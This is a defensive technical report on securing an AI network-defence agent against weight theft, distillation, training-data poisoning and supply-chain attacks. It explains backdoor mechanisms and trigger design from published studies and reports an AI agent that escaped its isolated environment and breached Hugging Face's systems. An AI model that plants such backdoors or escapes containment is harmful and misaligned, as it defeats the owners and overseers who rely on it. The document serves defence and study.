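- Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.
- OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress in February 2026 that Chinese companies were using intermediaries to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.
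- A senior White House official accused Moonshot in July of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build its own Kimi K3, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*.
- The National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on 8 September. The news site MeriTalk reports that it names six Chinese companies and alleges that they extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from US models.
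- Anthropic claimed the same month that it had disrupted attacks by seven Chinese laboratories since its February post, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.
- OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on 30 September, as reported by Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

China rejects the accusations. A commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including those in the US (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*). The ministry has also claimed that many US companies distilled Chinese models.

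The evidence that Chinese developers train on the output of US models is stronger, because some have published papers about it. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The documents don't prove the claims about fraudulent accounts. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities. A US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor.

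A developer may need little data for distillation. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples for training a Chinese model. A defence agent that makes one decision a second produces 5,000 decisions in less than an hour and a half. If its log records what the agent observed and did, the log can be used directly for distillation, and the company should protect it almost as carefully as the weights.

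DeepSeek's alleged requests also included tasks in which Claude graded other answers, so that its judgements could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Someone with access to a defence agent, even through an interface that protects its weights, might similarly train an attacker agent by rewarding it whenever the defender fails to respond.

Anthropic looks for large volumes of requests about a narrow ability, highly repetitive prompts, and accounts that share payment methods or send requests at the same times. The US agencies also recommend altering responses to make them less useful for training another model, but in a defence agent an altered response could leave a real attack unanswered. The electricity company has a simpler option because it doesn't sell access to its agent. It can accept requests only from its own monitoring system and the testing firm, and give the firm a fixed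 number of queries.

### How size affects theft

Limiting how much data can leave a network makes a large model harder to steal. The minimum time for a copy to leave over a connection is

$$t = \frac{8Nb}{R}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *b* is the number of bytes used to store each one, *R* is the speed of the connection in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. At 1 megabit per second, the CAGE2 winner's 20,938 parameters leave in 8 × 20,938 × 4 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.67 seconds. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes 8 million seconds.

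| Model | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE2 winner, 4 bytes per parameter | 84 kilobytes | 0.67 seconds |
| Network the size of AlphaGo's (8.2 million parameters), 4 bytes | 33 megabytes | 4 minutes |
| Language model with 8 billion parameters, 2 bytes | 16 gigabytes | 36 hours |
| Language model with 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte | 1 terabyte | 93 days |

A team that checks its network every day has many chances to notice a transfer that lasts 93 days, but almost none to interrupt one that takes less than a second. A hardware limit on transfer speed slows a theft even if nobody notices it. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

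No bandwidth limit would be useful for the small agent. To make stealing its weights take 93 days, the company would have to restrict the connection to about 0.08 bits per second. Choosing one of 36 actions takes about 5.2 bits, so the agent could send only about one order a minute. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send, and that other controls are necessary if it isn't.

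An agent built on a large language model may be less well protected than its size suggests. Developers can adapt such a model by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. A thief who can obtain the same base model elsewhere needs only the adapter and the agent's written instructions. At one megabit per second, copying an adapter with 100 million parameters at two bytes each takes about 27 minutes.

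Small agents are much easier to train in isolation. Lohn and colleagues timed the CAGE2 winner's training on one ordinary processor and one graphics chip. Each step took about 3.15 milliseconds to simulate, plus 0.97 milliseconds for the agent to choose an action, and updating the network took 232 milliseconds once every 20,000 steps. At those speeds, a million steps take about 70 minutes. The electricity company could train an agent of this size on a disconnected computer in a locked room, which would keep the weights away from the cloud company. The remaining risk would come mainly from people who can enter the room and from whatever they use to carry the finished agent out.

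### Running the agent locally or remotely

Where the finished agent runs affects how easily someone can steal or disrupt it. A local agent, which runs on the machines it defends, can respond quickly and keep working if an attacker cuts the network connection, but it is easier to steal.

Having more copies makes theft more likely. Suppose the electricity company installs the agent in all 40 substations, and each has an independent 1% chance per year that someone copies its files. The chance that someone steals at least one copy in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. In practice the risks won't be independent, because the machines are identical and one flaw could expose all 40.

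A local agent also has to be small enough not to slow down the machine it protects. Lohn and colleagues expected that even a modest increase in size over the agents of 2023 might require separate computers with graphics chips. The agents most practical to run locally are therefore too small for a limit on outgoing data to protect.

With a remote agent, the company can use a larger model and guard a single copy in a separate data centre. But if an attacker blocks the messages between the agent and the network, the agent can't detect or respond to the attack. A forged report might cause the agent to isolate a healthy machine, and a forged order could isolate the machine directly. The data centre also becomes a more valuable target, because anyone who controls it may be able to issue orders to every substation.

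The company can reduce these risks by signing each message, so that the receiver can verify the sender, and numbering it, so that an attacker can't replay an old one. The agent and the substations should also send each other regular signals and raise an alarm when these stop. Each substation needs a few simple rules for periods without contact, such as keeping existing blocks in place and alerting staff. An attacker who controls a substation computer can still make it send false information with a valid signature, and attackers can also mislead local agents through their inputs.

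The electricity company would probably do best to run the agent on a dedicated server in its own control centre. The substations would run only small programs that report events and carry out orders, so a thief who stole one of these programs would learn little about how the agent makes decisions. The company would avoid sending live network data to an outside cloud provider, though it would have to maintain the server itself.

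Some agents have to run locally, such as those on military drones, which may lose their connection for long periods. An enemy may capture a drone, so developers should assume that someone will eventually obtain a copy of the agent, and should give it only the data and keys it needs for the current mission. They should also test the agent against attackers who have had unlimited time to study it.

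### Signs of theft and what to do next

A theft may leave few traces, especially if the agent is small. These signs should prompt an investigation:

- an account reads the weights or simulator without a task that requires it
- someone finds a copy that isn't in the register
- someone opens a decoy, such as a false weights file that nobody has a reason to use
- an account that belonged to a contractor's former employee becomes active
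- the agent receives many similar requests that don't correspond to events on the network
- an intruder on the live network repeatedly chooses actions that the agent is known to miss.

None of these signs proves a theft. A skilled intruder might avoid the agent's defences without having a copy, and a developer might forget to register a file. The absence of signs doesn't show that the agent is safe either, because most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, according to RAND. The company should keep access logs for several years, in a system that developers and cloud administrators can't alter.

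RAND leaves planning for the aftermath of a theft outside its report. The electricity company could proceed as follows.

1. **Stop further access and preserve the evidence.** Copy the logs before anyone rebuilds a machine, suspend the affected accounts, and replace every password and key that the thief could have read.
2. **Find out what the thief took and whether anything changed.** Compare the weights, simulator and deployment package with copies stored offline before the intrusion. Until they match, treat the live agent as possibly altered.
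3. **Reduce the agent's authority.** Require staff to approve disruptive actions, such as isolating a control-room machine, while allowing the agent to continue with low-risk ones.
4. **Attack the company's own copy.** The thief can now look for weaknesses in private, so the company has to find and correct them first.
5. **Replace the agent.** A new agent trained in the same way may have the same weaknesses. The company should use different attackers and simulated networks in training, then test the new agent against every attack that beat the old one.
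6. **Deal with whatever else the thief took.** If it was the simulator or incident data, change the parts of the network that it reveals, such as remote-access routes and the location of decoys. If it was the attacker agent, warn the national cybersecurity agency and use the company's remaining copy to work out how other defenders could recognise its attacks. If it was the licensed base model, tell the vendor.

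## Protecting training data, simulators and the training process

Even if a company keeps its defence agent secret, an attacker can alter the agent before deployment by tampering with its incident data, simulator, reward code, attacker agent or base model. Researchers call it poisoning when an attacker alters what a model learns from to make it behave as the attacker wants.

### Poisoning and backdoors

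Some poisoning makes an agent worse at defending a network. Ordinary tests can reveal this, because the agent loses machines it should have saved. A backdoor is harder to find, because the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For a defence agent, the trigger might be an unusual but harmless series of connections, and the hidden behaviour might be to leave one server undefended.

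Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, define a successful backdoor with two quantities. Let *S* be the set of situations the agent can meet, δ(*s*) the situation *s* with the trigger added, and *a*⁺ the action the attacker has chosen. The poisoned agent's policy, π⁺, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Then

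$$\text{attack success} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \pi^{+}(\delta(s), a^{+})$$

The other quantity measures how far the poisoning changes normal performance. Here π is the policy of a clean agent, and *V*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from situation *s* onwards in the untampered environment:

$$\text{change in normal performance} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \left| V_{\pi^{+}}(s) - V_{\pi}(s) \right|$$

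The attacker wants attack success close to 1 and the change in normal performance close to 0.

In the earlier example of the compromised file server, a backdoored agent restores the server in every ordinary test and scores −0.69 over five steps, exactly the same as a clean agent. When the trigger is present, it does nothing and scores −7.78. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely ever to see the lower score.

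### Why a defence agent is an attractive target

A backdoor is useful only to someone who can present its trigger. This is an obstacle with many AI systems because the attacker doesn't control the input. A defence agent, however, monitors intruders' activity, so their scans, logins and file names become part of its input. An agent built on a language model may also read text that an intruder has put in the logs.

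The hidden behaviour can be very simple. The agent could do nothing at a key point in an intrusion, which gives the intruder time, and its owner may mistake this for an ordinary missed detection. It could also isolate healthy machines, which would let an attacker shut down a control room with the company's own tool.

Attackers may also get several chances to poison an agent, one each time the company retrains it to keep up with changes in the network. If the company adds records of real incidents to the training data, an intruder can contribute to that data by attacking the network.

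### Experiments in network defence

An early experiment shows that poisoning can do damage without a backdoor. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019), Han, Hubczenko and colleagues trained agents to protect a critical server on an emulated network of 100 machines. An agent could isolate or reconnect a machine, move the server or do nothing. Without tampering, the best agents preserved 92 machines in one version of the scenario and 82 in the other.

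The attacker knew about only a third to a half of the machines and had no access to the agent's model. At each training step, the attacker made up to two healthy machines appear compromised and up to two compromised ones appear healthy. Under the strongest attack, the agents lost the critical server in almost every run. The attack also worked against a different learning algorithm from the one the attacker had used to plan it, so keeping the choice of algorithm secret would not have helped.

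Han and colleagues then tried to undo the tampering. Their method searches for small corrections to each reported state that make the agent's preferred action look as good as possible, assuming the attacker did the opposite. This reduced how often the agent lost the server to less than 30% of runs on average, and it did little harm when there was no attack. But the search covers every machine on the network, which slowed training considerably.

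Rathbun and colleagues studied backdoors planted by an attacker who can read and rewrite the record of each finished training episode before the agent learns from it, but can't change the simulator's source code. Earlier attacks of this kind used rewards far outside the normal range. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, they produced values from −5 to +6. A rule that rejects any reward outside the normal range would catch these attacks, and many training programs already limit rewards to a fixed range.

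An example from the paper shows why the limit works against the earlier attacks. Suppose the right action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, while the attacker's chosen action ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the right action is worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9. An attacker who can only change rewards, and only within the normal range, can make their chosen action worth at most 1, so the agent still prefers the right action.

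The newer attack also falsifies the record of what the agent did, so good outcomes that followed the right action appear to have followed the attacker's action. The attacker's action then seems to be worth 1 + 9 = 10. Every reward is within its normal range, so the rule does not detect the attack. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the attack, an agent that learns perfectly will always take the attacker's action when it observes the trigger and will act optimally otherwise.

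They tested the attack on seven tasks, including CAGE-2, the network-defence simulator described earlier. The attacker's aim was to make the agent do nothing when it saw the trigger. With the trigger in 0.5% of training steps, the backdoor worked about 30% of the time. At 1% it worked 93% of the time, and at 1.5% it always worked. Two earlier attacks, when limited to normal rewards, never exceeded 6%. Heavier poisoning did not make the agents noticeably worse at their normal job. Their average scores without the trigger were −45.5, −51.0 and −49.4 at poisoning rates of 1%, 1.5% and 2%, and scores varied by about as much between training runs at the same rate.

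This is good evidence that a network-defence agent can learn a backdoor, but weaker evidence that an intruder could use one. The trigger was an extra value that the researchers added to the agent's observation, and no event on the simulated network could have produced it. They chose it so that no ordinary situation would resemble a triggered one. The attacker would also need software running inside the training process for hours, rather than a single forged file, because training lasted five million steps and a rate of 1% means altering about 50,000 of them.

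### A hostile opponent

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, show that an attacker may not need access to the training records. They hide the attack in a third-party opponent that a developer's agent trains against. The opponent makes only legal moves and can't tamper with the agent's observations, rewards or weights. Occasionally it makes a short series of moves that serves as the trigger. If the agent responds as the attacker wants, the opponent starts to lose on purpose, so the agent learns that the response leads to higher rewards.

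The main tests used the Atari games Pong, Boxing and Surround. When the chance of starting the trigger was 3%, the backdoor worked between 31% and 91% of the time, depending on the game and the agent's design. Agents with a longer memory were more vulnerable. The rate was highest in Boxing, where the players' moves affect each other most. That agent's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when its opponent spent 30% of the time on the trigger.

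The attack sometimes lowered an agent's performance even when nobody used the trigger against it. One Pong agent scored 18.9 after clean training, 15.3 after training with a 3% trigger rate, and 12.2 at 5%. Liu and colleagues argue that the training statistics remain within a plausible range, so a developer would struggle to spot the attack. But a developer who had trained many clean agents on the same task might notice a drop of this size.

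The electricity company ranked its attacker agent last for integrity, but the company's own developers had built it. A downloaded attacker agent would belong near the top of that ranking. This is another reason to begin with scripted attackers, since staff can read every rule in a short script.

### Backdoors in agents built on language models

Developers of language-model agents often train them on records of an agent doing the task. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor during this process. The agents served customers in one set of tests and did tasks on websites in the other. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send private information to the attacker's server.

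| Route | What the attacker does | Success in customer service | Success on websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Adds poisoned examples to the developer's data | 97.1% with 100 examples | 99.1% with 454 examples |
| Base model | Releases a backdoored model, which the developer trains further on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| Collection environment | Plants instructions in a web page or tool, which affect a "teacher" model while the developer records its actions | 100% with 200 examples | 91.7% with 1,242 examples |

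Poisoning the collection environment is the route that most resembles the danger from real incident data, because the attacker never touches the developer's files. The teacher model reads the planted instructions and obeys them, and the smaller model learns from its example. Language models sometimes obey such instructions without any poisoning, so Boisvert and colleagues checked how much the poisoned training added. Before that training, the smaller models obeyed 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on websites.

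In the customer-service version of this attack, the agent's success rate on normal tasks rose from 22.6% before the poisoned training to 43.8% after it. A developer would see a large improvement and have no obvious reason to investigate.

The base-model results matter most to the electricity company, which licenses its model from a vendor. The researchers poisoned up to half of the base models' training examples. That is a large share, but someone who releases a model can poison as much of its training data as they like. Further training on as many as 5,000 clean examples did not remove the customer-service backdoor. The website backdoor stayed fully effective even after further training on a clean copy of the original training data.

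Reinforcement learning did not remove a backdoor either. In an agent for which 5% of the training examples had been poisoned, three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks raised the normal success rate from 35.4% to 45.3%, but lowered the attack success rate only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, and the trigger never appeared, so nothing in the training discouraged the hidden behaviour. At the same poisoning rate, the backdoor worked 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time in larger models with 7 to 32 billion.

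A developer can also introduce a backdoor into a base model by accident, by training it on poisoned text from the internet. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changes with model size. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make attacks on large models impractical. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents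 made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers gave finished models further training. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Developers therefore can't rely on a large amount of clean data to dilute a small amount of poisoned data.

Producing gibberish is much simpler than misbehaving on a network. Souly and colleagues did not test backdoors that make agents take harmful actions, or whether a backdoor from early training survives the later stages that turn a model into a finished product. *Malice in Agentland* partly fills the first gap. In its customer-service tests, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced a 1% success rate and 100 produced 97%. But the amount of clean data stayed the same, so these tests can't show whether success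 depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the total.

### How far the results apply to network defence

All five studies are laboratory demonstrations, and the CAGE-2 experiment is the most direct evidence about backdoors in defence agents. It suggests that results from games overstate the danger. The same attack worked every time in four Atari games with the trigger in at most 0.3% of steps, but needed it in about 1% of steps in CAGE-2. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that CAGE-2 is harder to poison because it offers many actions and doing nothing is always a poor choice there. On a real network, doing nothing is usually correct, so an attacker might find it easier to teach an agent to do nothing at the wrong time.

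Delivering the trigger is likely to be harder on a network than in a game, where both players can see the whole screen. The defender's tools miss many of an intruder's actions. If a trigger consists of four independent events and the tools detect each one half the time, the agent observes all four in 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of attempts. An intruder could use events that the tools detect more reliably, but these are also more likely to alert staff.

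A hostile opponent also has to work out what the defender did before it can reward the right response. In Pong the defender's move is visible, but an attacker agent on a network may see only that a machine has stopped answering. However, the attacker agent has a lot of influence over a network defender's reward, which depends largely on how many machines the attacker compromises. The attack is therefore plausible in a cyber simulator, but the success rates from Atari games are a poor guide to how often it would work.

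The web and customer-service results probably apply more directly to defence agents built on language models. Like the tested agents, these agents read text from tools and decide which tool to use next, and trigger text in a log can reach them intact. The company could prevent the data theft in these tests by blocking the agent's outgoing connections, but it can't block the agent from isolating machines or ignoring alerts, because those are normal parts of the job. Backdoors that fit the job may also be harder to notice. When Boisvert and colleagues designed a backdoor to divert an agent from its task to another website, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

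The attack mechanisms are more likely to apply to the electricity company than the measured success rates are. The company should assume that someone with lasting access to its training process could plant a backdoor, but it has no good estimate of how often the backdoor would work.

### Controlling and recording changes

The company can protect its training in six steps. None of the five studies tests these steps together, so the judgements here about what each one stops are based mainly on how the attacks work.

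The first step is to limit who can change the data, simulator, reward code and attacker agent. The contractor, for example, could lose its direct access to the simulator and instead send each new version to the electricity company's staff to install. During a training run, only the training program should be able to write to the stored episodes. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating training systems to make them hard for an attacker to reach, which is easy for an agent small enough to train on one disconnected computer.

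These limits stop an outsider from rewriting training records or falsifying the state of simulated machines, but they don't protect against a hostile opponent, which changes no files, or a base model that arrives with a backdoor. The company can reduce the danger from opponents by refusing any outside attacker agent that comes with its own code. The opponent in *Fox in the Henhouse* needs such code to track its reward and switch between behaviours, although later versions might not need it.

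Restricting who can write to the training data doesn't stop an intruder from creating false incident records by attacking the live network. The company should keep new incident data apart from the training data until someone has checked where each record came from. It should also exclude data from any period in which an intruder may have controlled the machines that reported the events.

Automatic screening can help only a little against poisoned training data. Boisvert and colleagues tested four AI models designed to flag harmful content. None caught more than 8% of the examples that an attacker had added directly, and the model that caught the most in the customer-service data also flagged 52% of the harmless examples. The best result was on data from poisoned websites, where one model caught 69% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. It still missed more than 370, and 225 had been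 enough for a backdoor to begin working in the direct attack.

Next, staff should record every change to these items, with the author, the approver and a hash of the new file. For each training run, they should also record the exact version of everything it used and the random seed, a starting number that lets them repeat the run. This log should be kept in the same protected system as the access logs. It can't stop an attack by itself, but if someone later discovers a poisoned file, staff can use the log to find every agent trained on it.

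The simulator should keep its own record of each training step where the training program can't alter it. The attack on CAGE-2 changes observations, actions and rewards after the simulator has produced them, so automatically comparing the simulator's record with the stored episodes should expose it. Training speed may be another clue. On the same computer, the CAGE-2 attack's software ran Q\*bert at 730 steps a second, compared with 987 and 1,038 for the two earlier attacks. However, Rathbun and colleagues expect that an attacker could make up much of the difference by doing the extra work in parallel. Neither check works if the attacker has altered the simulator itself, and no log can show that an incident record was already false when it arrived.

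Separating duties protects the company from its own staff and from anyone who steals a staff member's login. No one person should be able to write a change, approve it and start the training run that uses it. If a language model wrote part of the reward code, the reviewer should treat that part as if an outsider had written it. The testing firm should design its own scenarios, so that a developer who tampers with the simulator can't also choose the tests.

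This step stops an attacker who acts alone, but it fails if two people work together or the reviewer can't recognise poisoned data. In the website experiments, the trigger was in a part of the page that the agent could read but a human viewer couldn't see. Reviewers should therefore examine the raw data that the agent receives, not a version formatted for display.

### Trusted data, retraining and comparison

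The company should also keep some trusted data out of training, such as a few hundred incidents and simulated attacks that its own staff have collected, checked and stored offline. Every new agent then has to perform well on this data before anyone deploys it. This test should expose poisoning like that in the 2019 experiment, where the agents became much worse at protecting the server. It would probably miss a backdoor, because the data is unlikely to contain the trigger. Tests that actively search for backdoors are part of checking the finished agent.

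If the company finds poison, or has good reason to suspect it, it should retrain from a known state rather than try to repair the agent. Clean training failed to remove the backdoors in *Malice in Agentland*. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, 128,000 more training steps against normal opponents reduced one backdoor's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%. Souly and colleagues had somewhat better results with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Further clean training gradually weakened it, but how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poison, which a defender wouldn't know.

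For a small agent, a known state means new random weights, together with data, a simulator and reward code from before the tampering. The company can use its log of changes and hashes to find these versions. Retraining then removes whatever the old weights had learned, but if the source of the poison is still there, the new agent will learn the same backdoor. An agent built on a language model is harder to restore, because the company can discard its own training but can't retrain the vendor's model. If the base model is the source of the poison, the company has to replace it.

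The last step is to train a second agent independently and compare the two. If they have no common source, a backdoor in one is unlikely to be in the other, so the trigger should make them disagree. The two agents should have different training data, simulators and opponents, and different base models if they use any. Changing only the random seed isn't enough. The 93% success rate on CAGE-2 is an average over five agents with different seeds, all trained under the same attack.

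Healthy agents also choose different actions, because there is often more than one good response. Han and colleagues found several equally good ways to defend their network in one version of the scenario. The company should therefore compare the results of the agents' actions and concentrate on serious differences, such as when one agent would isolate a compromised server and the other would ignore it. A comparison before deployment will miss a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the tests. It is more useful to keep the second agent running alongside the first on the live network, without the power to act, and to alert staff whenever the two differ seriously. If the deployed agent is about to isolate a control-room machine and the second agent would not, the system can wait for a person to decide. If the deployed agent does nothing during what the second agent treats as an attack, staff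 should investigate immediately.

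## Checking bought-in components and the finished agent

Controls on training do little to secure components that arrive finished, such as the base model, the contractor's simulator and the software libraries that developers download. The electricity company should check each component when it arrives, check the files again before installing them, and test the trained agent for backdoors before release. File checks take little effort and are reliable within their limits. Backdoor tests are much less reliable, so the company will have to accept or refuse an agent without being certain that it has no backdoors.

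### Packages and model files

Attackers often get malicious software packages to developers by giving them names that resemble popular packages, or by taking over a maintainer's account and releasing a malicious new version. The company should install only from an internal store of approved packages and specify the exact version and hash of each. It could also wait a week or two before adopting a routine release, because other users may discover a problem first. Urgent security fixes need a quicker route.

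Some model files can also run code as soon as someone opens them. The pickle format, which Python programs use to save models, can carry instructions as well as numbers, according to the security blog Hive Security. Some models also come with extra program code, which common loading software runs only if the user allows it. The company should accept weights only in a format that can't contain code, such as safetensors, and refuse any extra code that its staff haven't reviewed. Staff should first open new files on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or keys.

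Scanning model files for malicious code is a weaker protection than restricting their format. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported finding malicious code in the pickle files of two models on Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets. The repository's scanning tool had not flagged them. A buyer who accepted only code-free formats would have rejected both files without needing to recognise the malicious code.

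None of these measures can detect a backdoor in the weights. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes malware in a model file, which ordinary scanning tools may find, from behaviour the model has learned. A file of poisoned weights contains only numbers, so there is no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect.

### One file from build to installation

Suppose the contractor releases a new version of the simulator. With good controls, the file goes through these steps:

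1. A programmer changes the source code and a colleague approves the change. The code repository gives the approved version its own hash.
2. A build service, which turns source code into an installable package, fetches that version and builds the package on a clean machine.
3. The build service calculates the package's hash and creates a provenance record containing the hash, the source version, the build instructions and the service's identity. It signs the record with a secret key that the programmers can't read.
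4. The contractor publishes the package and the record.
5. The electricity company downloads both to an isolated computer. Staff calculate the package's hash again, compare it with the record, and verify the signature with a public key that the contractor sent them earlier by another route.
6. Staff check that the source version and build service are the ones they expected, then copy the package to the internal store. The installation program checks the hash once more.

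A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. A hash alone is weaker because someone who replaces a file on a website can also replace the hash published beside it.

Several open standards cover parts of this process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build is protected. Its first build level requires a provenance record, the second requires a hosted build service that signs the record, and the third requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from them. The in-toto framework provides a common format for signed records. It also lets a project's owner specify the required steps and who may carry them out, so a buyer can check whether the output of one step was the input of the next.

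Model signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), provides a tool for signing AI models. A model usually consists of several files, including its settings and the table that converts text into numbers. The tool signs a list of hashes covering all these files, because someone could change how a model behaves by editing its settings alone.

A valid signature proves where a file came from, but the file may still be harmful. The table shows what happens when an attacker interferes at different points.

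| What happens | Signature check | Provenance check | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the package on the download site | Detects it | Detects it | A copy from another source |
| Someone steals the contractor's release key and signs a package built on a laptop | Misses it | Detects it, if the build service has its own key | Cancelling the stolen key |
| An attacker controls the build service | Misses it | Misses it | Building the package on two separate services and comparing the hashes |
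| A hostile change to the source code passes review | Misses it | Misses it, but later helps to trace the change | Running the software in isolation first |
| An attacker offers a genuine old version with a known flaw as an update | Misses it | Detects it only if staff check the version | Refusing older versions automatically |
| A supplier signs a model trained on poisoned data | Misses it | Misses it | Tests for backdoors |

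Two builds produce the same hash only if the process is exactly repeatable. Software developers can often arrange this, but two training runs of a large model are unlikely to produce identical weights. Comparing hashes may work for a very small agent if the supplier provides the data, code and random seed.

The electricity company should require two people to sign each update, and the signed content should include a version number and expiry date. The company should install the update on a test machine, then at one substation, before sending it to the other 39. If staff have to return to an older version after a fault, they need a separate signed authorisation.

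### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Datasets, like software, can carry attacks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces an intrusion in July to a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder then collected login credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

The intruder was an AI agent, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). The agent had escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in a package proxy, a server that supplies outside software to machines without open internet access. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, identifies the proxy as JFrog's Artifactory and reports that JFrog has released a fixed version. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI connected its escaped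 agent with the breach only on 20 July, after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Hugging Face initially reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no tampering with public models and had checked its published packages and software images. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account in which the agent also reached the systems that manage source code. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to cybersecurity exercises.

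Hugging Face found no unauthorised package that had shipped. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this doesn't prove the intruder couldn't have changed one. A customer who had downloaded a model that month could have compared its hash with that of a copy from before the breach. If the model's developer had signed it with a key kept outside Hugging Face, the customer could also have checked it without relying on the repository.

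Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with help from a language model that sorts security alerts. The model connected signals that might otherwise have been lost among routine ones. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Running each upload on an isolated machine without credentials would probably have contained the attack much earlier. Hugging Face has closed the two routes by which datasets could run code. A signature check on the dataset would not have helped, because an attacker can sign their own file. At OpenAI, a list of components could not have revealed a flaw that nobody knew about, but tighter limits on what the proxy could reach might have contained the agent. The electricity company's internal package store is a similar server, so it belongs on the inventory and should have as few connections as possible.

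When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers instead. A defence agent that depends on a hosted model could have its requests blocked in the same way during an attack, so buyers' acceptance tests should include real attack logs.

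### What ordinary tests can prove

Once the components have passed these checks and training is complete, the company has to test the agent itself. Ordinary tests measure how often the agent fails in the situations that testers give it. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* successful trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

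$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 independent trials without a failure, *p* is about 0.0003, or 0.03%. If each trial is a single decision and the agent makes one decision a second, that rate still allows about 26 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials.

This limit applies only to situations like those tested, which are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. Suppose an agent has 62 yes-or-no inputs, the same number as the CAGE2 winner. Those inputs have 2⁶² possible combinations, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. If only one combination is the trigger, 10,000 random tests have about a 2 in 10¹⁵ chance of finding it. Testing every combination at a million a second would take about 146,000 years.

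A less specific trigger is easier to find. If it depends on only 10 of the inputs, one random combination in 1,024 contains it, and 10,000 random tests will almost certainly include it several times. If it depends on 20, the chance of finding it falls to about 1%. Tests based on realistic incidents may do worse than random ones because they repeat the same few patterns.

The company can search more systematically around the situations that matter most. It could start with a compromised file server that the agent should restore, then try all 597,618 ways of changing up to four of the 62 inputs. At the 0.97 milliseconds per decision that Lohn and colleagues measured, the search takes about 10 minutes. Staff would investigate any variation in which the server is still compromised but the agent does nothing. The search would miss a trigger that depends on changing more than four inputs or on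 a series of events.

Testers should also try values that the network can't produce. The CAGE-2 backdoor described earlier used such a value as its trigger. A simple filter that rejects impossible inputs before they reach the agent would block this kind of trigger even if the backdoor remained.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A more direct approach is to recover the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for language models that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The Microsoft researchers rely on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them.

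The scanner first gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different settings. The model often reproduces parts of its training data, including poisoned examples. The scanner then looks for pieces of text that recur in the output and scores each one, *x*, by adding it to a set of ordinary prompts, *P*:

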